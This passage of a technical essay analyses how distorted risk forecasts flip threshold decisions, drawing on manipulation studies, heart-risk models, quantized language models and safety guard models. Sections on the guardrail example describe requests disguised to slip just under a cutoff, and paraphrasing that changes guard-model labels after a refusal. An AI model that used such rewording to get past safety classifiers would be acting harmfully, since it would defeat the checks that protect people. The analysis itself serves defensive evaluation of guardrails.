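**n^(−β(1+κ)/(2β+D)).**

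With two features and β = 2, the bound on regret falls like n^(−1/3) if nothing limits the crowding near the cutoff, and like n^(−2/3) if κ is 1. Ten times as much data divides the bound by 2.2 in the first case and by 4.6 in the second. The bound falls much more slowly when there are many features. With twenty, the rate for κ = 1 is n^(−1/6), and ten times as much data cuts the bound by only about a third.

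This paper disproved the conjectures that no method could beat 1/n and that plug-in rules were generally slower than direct searches for a good decision rule. The plug-in rate is faster than 1/n whenever β(κ − 1) exceeds D, and regret falls exponentially in n when there is an empty gap around the cutoff. When κβ is at most D, a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on the plug-in rate across all problems that meet the assumptions. The lower bound doesn't cover the rates faster than 1/n.

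Those very fast rates are limited to rather special problems, because they can't occur if the probability crosses the cutoff inside the region where the data lie. In Audibert and Tsybakov's example of such a problem, the probability touches one half at a single point and is lower everywhere else, so the same action is best for practically every case. Audibert and Tsybakov also find slower rates when the data have thin patches. With two features, β = 2 and κ = 1, the best possible rate slows from n^(−2/3) to n^(−1/2), and no value of κ makes it faster than 1/n.

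These results apply to errors caused by limited data, and they assume a method that suits the problem. They may not hold for a predictor that is systematically wrong near the cutoff, so the bounds based on root mean square error are safer in that case.

### More than two actions

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) extends the argument to problems with many possible actions, such as choosing a delivery route when travel times are uncertain. A planner predicts the expected travel time of every leg and takes the route with the lowest predicted total. The paper replaces the distance from p to t with the gap in expected cost (here, travel time) between the best action and the next best, and its margin condition limits how often this gap is small. If the features have a bounded density and expected costs depend linearly on them, κ is 1.

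The derivation that assumes a limit on every error also applies here. If the predicted cost of each action is wrong by at most d, the action that looks best can be at most 2d worse than the best one. The choice can be wrong only where the gap between the best and second-best actions is at most 2d, so regret is again of order d^(1+κ).

The guardrail with a human reviewer allows requests with predicted probabilities below 0.5%, sends those between 0.5% and 3% to review, and blocks those above 3%. Suppose the density of requests is 5 near both cutoffs. A downward shift of 0.1 percentage points then flips 5,000 decisions at each cutoff, or 10,000 in total. The regret from a flip rises by 80 units per unit of distance from the first cutoff and by 20 from the second, compared with 100 for the guardrail without a reviewer. Adding the review action therefore doubles the number of flips but leaves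 the total regret unchanged, at 200 + 50 = 250 units.

Hu and colleagues also compare plug-in decisions with a direct method, which chooses its model by the cost of the resulting decisions. For a standard parametric model with κ = 1, regret falls like 1/n for the plug-in method but only like about n^(−2/3) for the direct method, because the direct method uses only the decisions each model implies and discards the model's other information about costs. In a simulation with a single feature, the measured exponents were −1.02 for the plug-in method and −0.669 for the direct method.

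These results require the true relationship to be among the models considered. Hu and colleagues ran a second simulation, a shortest-path problem on a grid, in which they fitted a linear model to a nonlinear relationship. There, a method trained to minimize the losses from its decisions did better than the plug-in rule. When they used a flexible model, the plug-in rule did better again. So someone who has to use a crude model may do better to train it for her own decision, but with a good model she loses little by predicting first and deciding afterwards.

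### People who know where the cutoff is

The margin condition treats the spread of cases as fixed, but people who know the cutoff may change their scores to qualify. In Colombia, the government gave each family a poverty score from 0 to 100, and urban families at or below 47 qualified for subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined records covering about 18 million people. Local officials learned the scoring formula some time after July 1997, and a sharp jump in the number of families then appeared exactly at 47. The distribution of scores stayed smooth in household surveys where nobody had a reason to cheat. Camacho and Conover also found places where suspiciously many families had given almost identical answers in the same month, and 97% of these families had scores below 47.

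Teachers in New York did something similar with the state's high school exit exams, which they marked in their own schools. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass marks. The published version finds that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by roughly 10.

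In the usual theory of such behaviour, which machine-learning researchers call *strategic classification*, people know the rule perfectly and move only if the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that this produces a cluster of cases exactly at the boundary and an empty region on the rejected side. But they point out that American credit scores from 2003 had no jump at 620, a common cutoff for prime loans, and that restaurant ratings on Yelp had none at the points where the site rounds to the next half star, although restaurants can post fake reviews. The jump in the New York scores disappeared after a reform prevented teachers from adjusting them, even though students still had good reason to aim for the pass mark.

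Bunching affects κ differently depending on whether people change the reference probability or only the prediction. Suppose the guardrail's users learn its cutoff, and the 20,000 whose requests have a 1.0% to 1.4% chance of harm get them scored below it.

They might make their requests safer, so that the reference probability actually falls to 0.995%. A predictor that overstates risks by just 0.01 percentage points then flips all 20,000, plus the 500 it would have flipped without the bunching. For errors of this size, κ is in effect 0 below the cutoff. Above the cutoff there is now a gap, so a predictor that understates risks flips nothing until its error reaches 0.4 percentage points. The operator loses only about 100 units from the 20,000 flips, because the requests are so close to break-even, but the flips stop 20,000 people from doing something that would be slightly better to allow than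 to block.

Or the users might disguise their requests, so that the prediction falls to just under 1% while the danger stays the same. The reference probabilities and κ don't change, and the disguise distorts only the predictions for requests near the cutoff. The guardrail then allows 20,000 requests it should have blocked, which adds about 4,000 units of loss, even though the root-mean-square distortion over the whole million requests is only 0.033 percentage points. A uniform downward shift of that size would flip the decisions on about 1,600 requests and add 27 units of loss. The people being judged can therefore concentrate distortion near the cutoff, even if the predictor isn't designed to do so.

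The Colombian and New York jumps are mostly of this kind. Answers on a form changed without families becoming poorer, and marks rose without students learning more. Both cases are good evidence that distortion clusters at known cutoffs, but they provide little evidence about whether true probabilities do. When people do change the underlying facts, they are unlikely to land exactly on the cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which everyone aims at a slightly wrong version of the rule, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) describes people who undershoot or overshoot because they misjudge which features count. Such errors spread out the cluster and bring κ back to 1, with a larger constant. If the 20,000 safer requests were spread evenly between 0.9% and 1.0%, the density there would be 25 instead of 5, and a small overstatement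 would flip five times as many requests as before.

A count of cases near the cutoff can go out of date once the cutoff is known, because people may change their behavior in response. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) identifies this effect of a classifier on its own population as the hard part of designing one. People can respond only where they can anticipate the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) gives tax compliance and eligibility for benefits as examples where they can, and medical diagnosis as one where they can't. A guardrail is more like the tax example if the agent it screens can reword a blocked request and try again. Keeping the cutoff secret would help only for a while because, as *Strategic Classification* (2015) points out, an outsider can often work out a rule from its decisions.

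## Flipped decisions measured in medicine and machine learning

Researchers can rarely count flips directly, because nobody knows the reference probability of a real case. They can count disagreements, cases where two predictors given the same facts produce probabilities on opposite sides of the cutoff. If there are only two actions, a disagreement means exactly one of the predictors has flipped the decision, whatever the reference probability is. The count doesn't show which predictor flipped it or how much harm the flip did, and it misses cases that both predictors flip.

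### Two heart-risk models with the same accuracy

Doctors in the UK use a calculator called QRISK to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. If the risk is 10% or more, they may prescribe a statin, which lowers cholesterol. In *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019) applied the QRISK3 version to 3.6 million patients at 392 general practices. They also fitted a second model that adjusted for each practice, because recorded rates of disease varied about threefold between practices.

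The two models did equally well on the usual tests. Both had a Brier score of 0.067. The C-statistic, which is the chance that a patient who falls ill had a higher estimate than one who doesn't, was 0.850 for QRISK3 and 0.852 for the adjusted model. Near the cutoff, though, they often disagreed:

| QRISK3 estimate | Patients | Share on the other side of 10% in the adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% to 7.5% | 96,981 | 1.0% |
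| 7.5% to 8.5% | 82,768 | 6.0% |
| 8.5% to 9.5% | 72,098 | 19.7% |
| 10.5% to 11.5% | 56,550 | 24.4% |
| 11.5% to 12.5% | 50,278 | 9.1% |
| 12.5% to 13.5% | 45,126 | 2.4% |

Another 64,477 patients had estimates between 9.5% and 10.5%. That range contains the cutoff, so the published figures don't show how many of them crossed it. Outside that range, about 40,000 patients crossed the cutoff, or 1.1% of everyone in the study. Even if every patient within the range had also crossed, the total would be under 3%. About 70% of patients had an estimate below 6.5%, and almost none of them crossed.

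A typical adjustment raised or lowered a patient's estimated rate of disease by nearly a fifth, which moves a 10% risk by almost two percentage points. But the models had about the same net benefit at the 10% cutoff. Net benefit is a score that credits correct treatment and subtracts a penalty for needless treatment. The switches therefore seem to have done little harm on balance, although some patients may have gained and others lost.

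A model's confidence interval can badly understate this kind of variation. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, women with a risk of 3% to 4% on the older QRISK2 had an average 95% confidence interval of 3.3% to 3.6%. An alternative model gave the same women risks between 1.5% and 6.1%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients were in the data, which is small in a very large dataset.

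Statisticians can measure how this chance affects each person's decision by refitting the model on many random resamples of the original patients. They then calculate the share of refitted models that put the person on the other side of the cutoff from the original model. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* calls this share the classification instability index. In an example from *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, with a large dataset and a 10% cutoff, the index was small except for people very close to the cutoff.

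Changing the model can move estimates much further. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) compared heart-risk predictions from different techniques in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*. According to Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction*, patients with a conventional estimate of 9.5% to 10.5% got between 2.9% and 9.2% from a random forest and between 2.4% and 7.2% from a neural network. Nearly everyone just above the 10% cutoff would therefore have dropped below it. A likely reason is that commonly used machine-learning models ignore censoring. They count a patient who left the practice after three years as someone who stayed healthy for ten, which makes the risk look too low.

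### From the pooled cohort equations to PREVENT

From 2013, American guidelines recommended statins for many adults whose ten-year risk was at least 7.5% on a formula called the pooled cohort equations. In 2023 the American Heart Association published a replacement, PREVENT, which uses newer and much larger datasets, includes kidney function and leaves out race. According to the guideline extract in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, the two formulas rank patients about equally well, but PREVENT's estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower.

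In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, Diao, Shi and colleagues estimated the effect of switching to PREVENT while keeping the old cutoffs. They used a national survey of 7,765 adults, representing 187 million people. About 53% would move to a lower risk category and 0.4% to a higher one. About 14.3 million people would lose eligibility for statins and 2.6 million for blood-pressure drugs.

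Few of these people crossed the treatment threshold because of a tiny error. Among those who would lose a statin recommendation, the median risk fell by half, from 10.4% on the old equations to 5.3% on PREVENT. Only four people in the whole sample would gain a recommendation, so nearly all the changes were in one direction, whereas the changes from the British practice adjustment went both ways and largely cancelled out in the totals. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found a similar effect at Vanderbilt's primary care clinics, where eligibility fell by 78% among 36,430 patients not on statins. The comparable fall in Diao and colleagues' sample, among untreated people with no other reason for a statin, was 74%.

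The old equations were probably responsible for most of these disagreements. Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, checked both formulas against about ten years of outcomes for 6,098 participants in MESA, an American study. Depending on the risk category, the number of heart attacks and strokes was 50% to 64% of what the old equations predicted, and 81% to 115% of what PREVENT predicted. A predicted risk of 7.5% from the old equations therefore corresponded to a true risk of only about 4% to 5%, so keeping the 7.5% threshold with the new equations would have made the criteria for treatment much stricter.

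Diao and colleagues also estimated that about 5.8 million fewer adults would take statins, allowing for people who don't follow the advice. Over ten years, every hundred of these adults would have about 1.3 more heart attacks or strokes and one fewer new case of diabetes, which statins can bring on. Whether the change does harm overall depends on how one weighs these outcomes and the drug's other effects. The figures are projections from trial results rather than observations of people who lost a prescription.

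### New cutoffs for the new equations

The guidelines that later adopted PREVENT lowered the cutoffs too. For people with moderately raised blood pressure, the 2025 guideline replaced a cutoff of 10% on the old equations with 7.5% on a version of PREVENT that also counts heart failure. The statin guideline of March 2026 recommends treatment from 5% and considers it reasonable from 3%, according to Khan and Eaton's summary, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Guideline Central says one reason for the 3% level is that about as many adults would consider a statin as did with the 5% cutoff on the old equations. Another is that statins did more good than harm in trials where at least 3% of people had an event over ten years.

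*Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) applied the wider 2026 statin criteria to a national survey. *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) did the same for blood-pressure drugs. The table lists both results with the projection that uses the old cutoff and the MESA figures, which use only the new 5% cutoff.

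| Change | People in the sample | Lose the recommendation | Gain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins: PREVENT, old 7.5% cutoff | 7,765 | 7.6% | under 0.1% |
| Statins: PREVENT, new 5% cutoff (MESA) | 6,098 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Statins: wider 2026 criteria | 2,747 | 2.1% | 16.5% |
| Blood-pressure drugs: 2025 criteria | 5,578 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The wider 2026 criteria turn the projected loss of 14.3 million statin recommendations into a projected gain of about 11 million. PREVENT explains little of the gain. Two-thirds of the newly eligible people qualify only because the guideline now also uses thirty-year risk, and going back to the old equations would remove only 11% of them.

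Eligibility for blood-pressure drugs hardly changed, partly because it depends on the risk score for few people. Anyone with high enough blood pressure qualifies regardless of the score, as does anyone with moderately raised pressure and either diabetes or kidney disease. The few people who lost the recommendation had an average risk of 11.6% on the old equations and 6.5% on PREVENT, while those who gained it averaged 7.3% on the old equations and 8.7% on PREVENT. On average, both groups were within three percentage points of the cutoff on either scale.

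In MESA, the share of people with a statin recommendation fell only from 55.2% to 50.4%, but 721 people (11.8%) gained or lost one. The C-statistics of the two formulas were 0.730 and 0.727. The version of PREVENT also affects how many people get a recommendation. The full version adds a urine test, a blood-sugar test and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Without them, 54.0% would have had a recommendation instead of 50.4%, although the C-statistic was nearly the same at 0.722.

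MESA also recorded who later fell ill, which gives some idea of how much the switches mattered. Of the 506 people who lost the recommendation, 25 (4.9%) had a heart attack or stroke, as did 12 (5.6%) of the 215 who gained it. With so few events, these rates are statistically indistinguishable, and both are close to the new cutoff of 5%. The switches therefore made little difference to how well treatment reached people at high risk. Some participants already took statins, which would have lowered the rates somewhat.

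However, a group that averages 5% can include people well above or below that figure. Among people whom the new system moved into its low or borderline categories, those with heavy calcium deposits in their coronary arteries had an event rate of 12.0%. Neither formula uses a calcium scan, so neither could identify these people.

### Models that tie on accuracy

In machine learning, a problem has *predictive multiplicity* when several models perform about equally well but disagree about individuals. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of it. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if one competing model replaced the current one. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different prediction from the current one.

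Their simplest example has 100 cases in four groups of 25. Four linear models each get a different group wrong, so all of them are 75% accurate. Any two models disagree on 50 cases, and all four never agree on any case. When two yes-or-no predictions disagree, one of them must be wrong, so two models can't disagree on more cases than their combined number of errors. In the example that limit is 25 + 25 = 50, and every pair of models reaches it. Two models that are each 95% accurate could disagree on at most 10% of cases.

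Marx and colleagues then studied criminal defendants whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. A model 1% less accurate than the best one changed the prediction for over 17% of people, and 44% would have received a different prediction from at least one competing model. The researchers searched for the models that disagreed most, so an ordinary refit would probably change fewer predictions.

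Models can also agree on every yes-or-no prediction and still give very different probabilities. In an artificial example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two such classifiers gave the same case risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. They would disagree about that case at a cutoff of 20%, so agreement at one cutoff gives little assurance of agreement at another.

When a company updates a model, engineers call the share of predictions that change *churn*. If an update raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, churn could be as low as 1%, if the new version only corrects old mistakes, or as high as 19%, if it corrects all the old mistakes and makes new ones on 9% of cases. Engineers call the new mistakes *negative flips*, and users who relied on the old answers may notice them more than the improvement.

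### Compressed language models

Companies can make a language model cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. Developers used to judge the result mainly by accuracy on standard tests. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that this hides a lot. Some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right in similar numbers, so accuracy stays about the same while the model behaves differently for the people using it. (They call every such change a flip, whichever model is closer to the truth.)

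*BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantization to 4 bits barely changed a model's accuracy on questions about pictures but altered 265 of 9,000 answers, or 2.9%. Quantization could also shift the model's yes and no scores towards those it produces when average image data replace the picture. This shift can leave the answer unchanged, so a count of changed answers can miss it.

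The answers most likely to change are those the original model gave with little confidence. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) notes earlier evidence that quantization lowers confidence most on the questions where the original model had little. It also mentions a study of 802 altered copies of 19 models that related the rate of changed answers to *total variation*, which for a yes-or-no question is the change in the probability of "yes". *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that for 19 language models the rate of changed answers was close to the average total variation. The density argument used for the guardrail predicts this in a simple case. If a model's probabilities of "yes" are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an average change of 3 percentage points should move about 3% of them across 0.5.

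A model's answers can change even without quantization. *Sirius-Tiamat* describes work in which engineers first count how many answers change when they just restart the model, switch the software that runs it or process requests in different batches. Only changes beyond that number are due to compression.

### Rounding and batch size

Computers round each number they store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change how the hardware splits up its sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) traces this explanation to a 2025 study by Thinking Machines Lab, which also published software that avoids the problem.

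*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. With BF16, a common number format, the probability of the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) had an average standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points across batch sizes. With FP16, which stores three more binary digits of precision, it was 0.03 to 0.08 points. These differences matter most in long answers, because a change in one token changes the text the model uses to predict all the later ones.

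Rounding would probably cause little regret for the guardrail. Suppose the rounding errors in log-odds have the same spread at every probability, and this spread produces a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points at a probability of 50%. At 1%, the standard deviation is only about 0.02 points, because the same change in log-odds moves a small probability much less. If the errors are normally distributed, they flip about 800 decisions per million requests and add about 10 units of regret, compared with 99 units for a single allowed harm.

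### Safety classifiers and reworded prompts

Companies often screen a language model's inputs and outputs with a smaller *guard model*, which labels text as safe or unsafe. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models by rewording text without changing its meaning. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed, grouped by the score before rewording. Ambiguous scores are those from 0.25 to 0.75.

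| Guard model | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian v3.1, 8B | 0.06 | 23.6 | 60.0 |
| LLaMA Guard v3, 8B | 0.25 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.49 | 51.4 | 53.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.58 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Granite Guardian v3.1, 2B | 0.77 | 48.6 | 35.7 |
| LLaMA Guard v3, 1B | 0.80 | 76.9 | 75.0 |

High rates are expected for ambiguous scores, which lie near the boundary. The rates for confidently unsafe text are more worrying. If the boundary is at 0.5, the score must have moved by more than 0.25 to change the label. Text with the same meaning should have about the same probability of being unsafe, so at least one of the two scores must be wrong by more than 0.125. An error this large helps anyone who rewords a request after a refusal. However, some of the percentages may come from very few examples. For instance, 83.3% could be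 5 changes out of 6, and 35.7% could be 5 out of 14.

Most requests to a typical system are harmless, so even low rates of label changes for confidently safe text can affect many requests. If a million harmless requests had confidently safe scores, rewording them all would change about 600 labels with the most stable of the six models and about 8,000 with the least stable.

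## What a forecast is worth, and when distortion makes it worse than none

An operator whose guard model changes its label when someone rewords a request may still be better off with the model than without one. To find out, she can compare her expected cost when she acts on the forecasts with her expected cost when she ignores them and treats every request alike. The difference is the *value of information*:

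**value of a forecast = expected cost of the best fixed action − expected cost of acting on the forecast.**

Howard set out the idea of valuing information in 1966, with a clairvoyant who knows the outcome in advance as the limiting case. A forecast's value is in the same units as the costs, which must be on a scale where only expected cost matters. On such a scale, as the MUCM toolkit's *Decision-based Sensitivity Analysis* explains, a certain loss of 1 is as bad as a coin toss between losing 0 and losing 2.

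### Two groups of requests

Suppose 90% of the guardrail's requests have a 0.1% chance of harm and the other 10% have a 5% chance. Here the reference probability is the true frequency of harm in each group. The frequency over all requests is 0.59%, which is below the 1% cutoff, so an operator without a forecast does best to allow everything. The expected loss is then 0.0059 × 99 = 0.584 units per request, compared with 0.994 for blocking everything.

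With an undistorted forecast, she allows the first group and blocks the second. Harms in the first group add an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.001 × 99 = 0.089 units a request, and wrongly blocked requests in the second add 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The total is 0.184, so the forecast is worth **0.40 units a request**. Perfect information would reduce the loss to zero and be worth 0.584. The forecast provides about two-thirds of that value, although its probabilities never exceed 5%.

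An undistorted forecast can't have negative value for someone who applies her own break-even cutoff. Among the cases that share a forecast, she picks the action with the lower expected loss. The best fixed action is one of her two options, so her choice is at least as good in every such group, and therefore on average. This holds for any perfectly calibrated forecast, however coarse. *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg, 2015) reaches the same conclusion for medical models, and calls this kind of calibration "moderate".

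The guarantee doesn't extend to imposed cutoffs. If company policy sets the guardrail's cutoff at 0.05%, the guardrail blocks everything, and even an undistorted forecast is worth 0.584 − 0.994 = −0.41 units a request. The guarantee also doesn't extend to every subgroup. Suppose a calibrated predictor reports 2% for a mixture of requests, half with a 3.9% chance of harm and half with a 0.1% chance. Blocking them all is better than allowing them by 1 unit a request on average, but worse by 0.9 units a request for the safer half. Rothblum and Yona point out that a predictor can leave a protected group worse off in this way than no predictor would.

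Now suppose the predictor reports 1.1% for the first group instead of 0.1%, and the operator trusts it. The guardrail again blocks everything, and the forecast is worth **−0.41 units a request**. The regret formula gives the same answer. The distortion flips the decision on 90% of requests, each 0.9 percentage points from the cutoff, which adds 0.9 × 100 × 0.009 = 0.81 units, and 0.40 − 0.81 = −0.41. In general,

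**value of a distorted forecast = value of the undistorted forecast − average regret.**

A trusted forecast is worse than none when the regret caused by distortion exceeds the undistorted forecast's value. The damage is limited because that value can't be negative and the regret on a request is at most (a + b) times the distortion. Here the average distortion is 0.9 percentage points, so the forecast's value could not have been below −0.9.

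A distortion that moves no probability across a cutoff leaves the forecast's value unchanged. If the predictor reports 0.3% for the first group and 20% for the second, the operator still allows the first and blocks the second, and the forecast is still worth 0.40. Yet this predictor's average excess log loss is about 0.010 nats, higher than the 0.007 for the predictor that reports 1.1% and makes the guardrail block everything.

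### Relabelled forecasts and merged cases

An operator who knows that a reported 1.1% really means 0.1% can allow those requests and recover the full 0.40 units, because the predictor still separates them from the other group despite giving them the wrong probability. If it reports 5% for every request, she can't recover anything, because she can't tell which requests are dangerous.

| What the predictor reports | Value if she trusts it | Value if she knows the distortion |
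|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 5% (undistorted) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3% and 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.1% and 5% | −0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2% for the safer group, 0.5% for the other | −0.81 | 0.40 |
| 5% for the riskier group and a third of the safer one | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 5% for everyone | −0.41 | 0 |
| 0.59% for everyone | 0 | 0 |

A predictor that reverses the order of the groups is as useful as an undistorted one to somebody who knows about the reversal, whereas a calibrated predictor that gives everybody the average is worthless. In the row with partial merging, 40% of requests get a report of 5%, and their true frequency of harm is 1.3%. Blocking them is still right, but it saves much less than blocking the riskier group alone. If the predictor mixed half of the safer group in with the riskier one, the frequency would fall to 0.99%, just below the cutoff, and even a fully informed operator would do as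 well without the forecast.

Someone who sees outcomes can work out how the probabilities have been relabelled. If the operator let through 1,000 requests with a reported 1.1% chance of harm, she would expect 11 harms if the report was right and only one if the true chance was 0.1%. But the guardrail blocks these requests, so she never learns whether they would have caused harm. To find out, she would have to release some of them on purpose or pay someone to investigate them. Understated risks are easier to detect because the guardrail lets those requests through and she can see the resulting harms, but only after they have happened.

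Correcting every label may be unnecessary. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* shows that, when scores rise with the true frequency of the event, no relabelled version of a score is more useful at a given cutoff than one calibrated at that cutoff. The operator needs to know only which score corresponds to a 1% chance of harm, and can then move the cutoff there without changing the scores.

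### How likely a decision is to change, and how much the change saves

In the two-group example, the undistorted forecast changes the decision on 10% of requests and saves 4 units each time, so it is worth 0.40 units per request. The value of information is always the chance that the decision changes multiplied by the average saving when it does. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, used this value to measure how sensitive a decision is to an uncertain input. They objected that the existing measures were based only on how likely the decision was to change. The resulting change in payoff is often small, so these measures could make a decision look far more sensitive than it was.

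Choosing the input most likely to change the decision can also mean checking the wrong one. Suppose the guardrail would allow a request with a 0.95% chance of harm, and the operator has time to check one fact before deciding. The age of the sender's account is equally likely to raise the probability to 1.05% or lower it to 0.85%. An attached file has a 1% chance of containing something that raises the probability to 50%. If the file contains no such thing, the probability falls to about 0.45%.

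| Fact to check | Chance that the decision changes | Saving if it changes | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 50% | 0.05 units | 0.025 units |
| Attached file | 1% | 49 units | 0.49 units |

Checking the account is fifty times as likely to change the decision, but opening the file is worth about twenty times as much.

Felli and Hazen's *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999) applies the measure to a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option was surgery followed by radiation, which gave 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had judged the decision sensitive to five inputs, based on how close each was to the point where another treatment became best. Felli and Hazen found that learning any one of the five exactly would be worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, which is about nine days. Learning every uncertain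 input exactly would be worth about six weeks. The most valuable single input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which was not among the five.

The older method may not have caused the omission, since the tests Felli and Hazen list from the original analysis don't include varying that input. Their own figures also depend on probability distributions they chose to fit the original analysts' ranges and comments. A threshold analysis needs no such distributions, which is an advantage when nobody can justify a choice of distribution.

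Engineers have mostly measured something else, namely how much a model's output varies with each input. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend the value of information instead. One of their examples is a choice between three protection systems:

| System | Expected damage (€ million) | Cost (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
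|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.31 | 13 | 18.31 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 15 | 15.84 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 17 | 17.12 |

System 2 is the best choice. The expected damage under system 3 depends on its strength, which is uncertain, but system 3 costs €17 million even if it never fails, which is more than the total for system 2. If the strengths of the three systems are independent, learning the strength of system 3 can't change the choice, so it is worth nothing. Learning the strength of system 1 is worth something, because system 1 becomes the best choice if its expected damage turns out to be below €2.84 million.

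Testing inputs one at a time can still mislead. Straub and colleagues note that several inputs together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. Suppose half of all requests come from new accounts and half, independently, carry an attachment. The chance of harm is 1.8% for requests with both features and 0.1% for the rest. Knowing only that the account is new, or only that there is an attachment, gives a probability of 0.95%, so the guardrail still allows the request and either input alone is worth nothing. Using both inputs lets the guardrail block the riskiest quarter of requests, which is worth 0.2 units a request.

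The value of information counts only the decision-maker's own losses. For influence, as opposed to regret, it still matters how many decisions change.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors rarely have a full list of costs. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, got round this by starting from the cutoff, since the probability at which a patient would choose treatment shows how she weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment. For a cutoff t, they define

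**net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × t / (1 − t),**

where both shares are out of all cases. At a break-even cutoff, t / (1 − t) equals a / b, so the formula counts each false alarm as a / b of a miss. Multiplying net benefit by b gives the saving compared with never acting. For the guardrail with the undistorted forecast, net benefit is 0.005 − 0.095/99 = 0.00404, and 99 times this is the familiar 0.40 units.

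Rothblum and Yona describe a model's *clinical utility* as its net benefit minus the net benefit of the better default, acting on everybody or acting on nobody. This is the value of information again, measured in units of one miss. A model is *clinically harmful* if its clinical utility is negative at some cutoff.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the cutoff, showing how useful one predictor is to users who weigh false alarms and misses differently. The table gives the net benefit per million requests at three points on the curves for the two-group example.

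| Cutoff | Block nothing | Block everything | Undistorted forecast | Safer group reported at 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0 | 2,909 | 4,714 | 2,909 |
| 1% | 0 | −4,141 | 4,040 | −4,141 |
| 2% | 0 | −14,388 | 3,061 | 3,061 |

With a cutoff of 2%, the distorted forecast is as good as the undistorted one. With a cutoff of 0.3%, it is worth nothing, because the user would block everything with or without it. It is worse than no forecast only for users whose cutoffs lie between 0.59%, the overall frequency of harm, and 1.1%.

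### When miscalibration does harm

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, used simulated data to show that miscalibration makes treatment decisions less useful. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that this was to be expected, because net benefit is a proper scoring rule. Whether miscalibration makes the decisions harmful or only less useful depends on the direction of the error and on the cutoff.

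A predictor that only overstates risks can be worse than none only if the cutoff for acting is above the overall frequency of the event. If the cutoff is below that frequency, the best choice without a predictor is to act on everybody. Using the predictor changes that decision only when the predicted risk q is below the cutoff. The true risk p is then below the cutoff too, so holding back is right. By the same reasoning, a predictor that only understates risks can be worse than none only if the cutoff is below the overall frequency.

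Predictions that are too close to the overall frequency can't make decisions worse than having no forecast, whatever the break-even cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is above that frequency, so that a user without a forecast would act on nobody. With the forecast, she acts only if the predicted probability q is above the cutoff, and the true probability p is then higher still. Predictions that are too extreme can do harm whether the cutoff is above or below the overall frequency. When the direction of a model's errors is unknown, shrinking its predictions towards the overall frequency is therefore the more cautious choice, although it gives up some of their value.

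British doctors used to rely on the Framingham equation, an American formula for the risk of heart disease and stroke, with a cutoff of 20%. Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, checked a British version of it against the records of two million patients. The cutoff was well above the overall ten-year risk, which was about 8.7% for men and 6.6% for women, and overstating risk can do harm when the cutoff is that high. The equation overstated men's risk by about five percentage points at all ages. For women, it didn't capture the effect of age properly.

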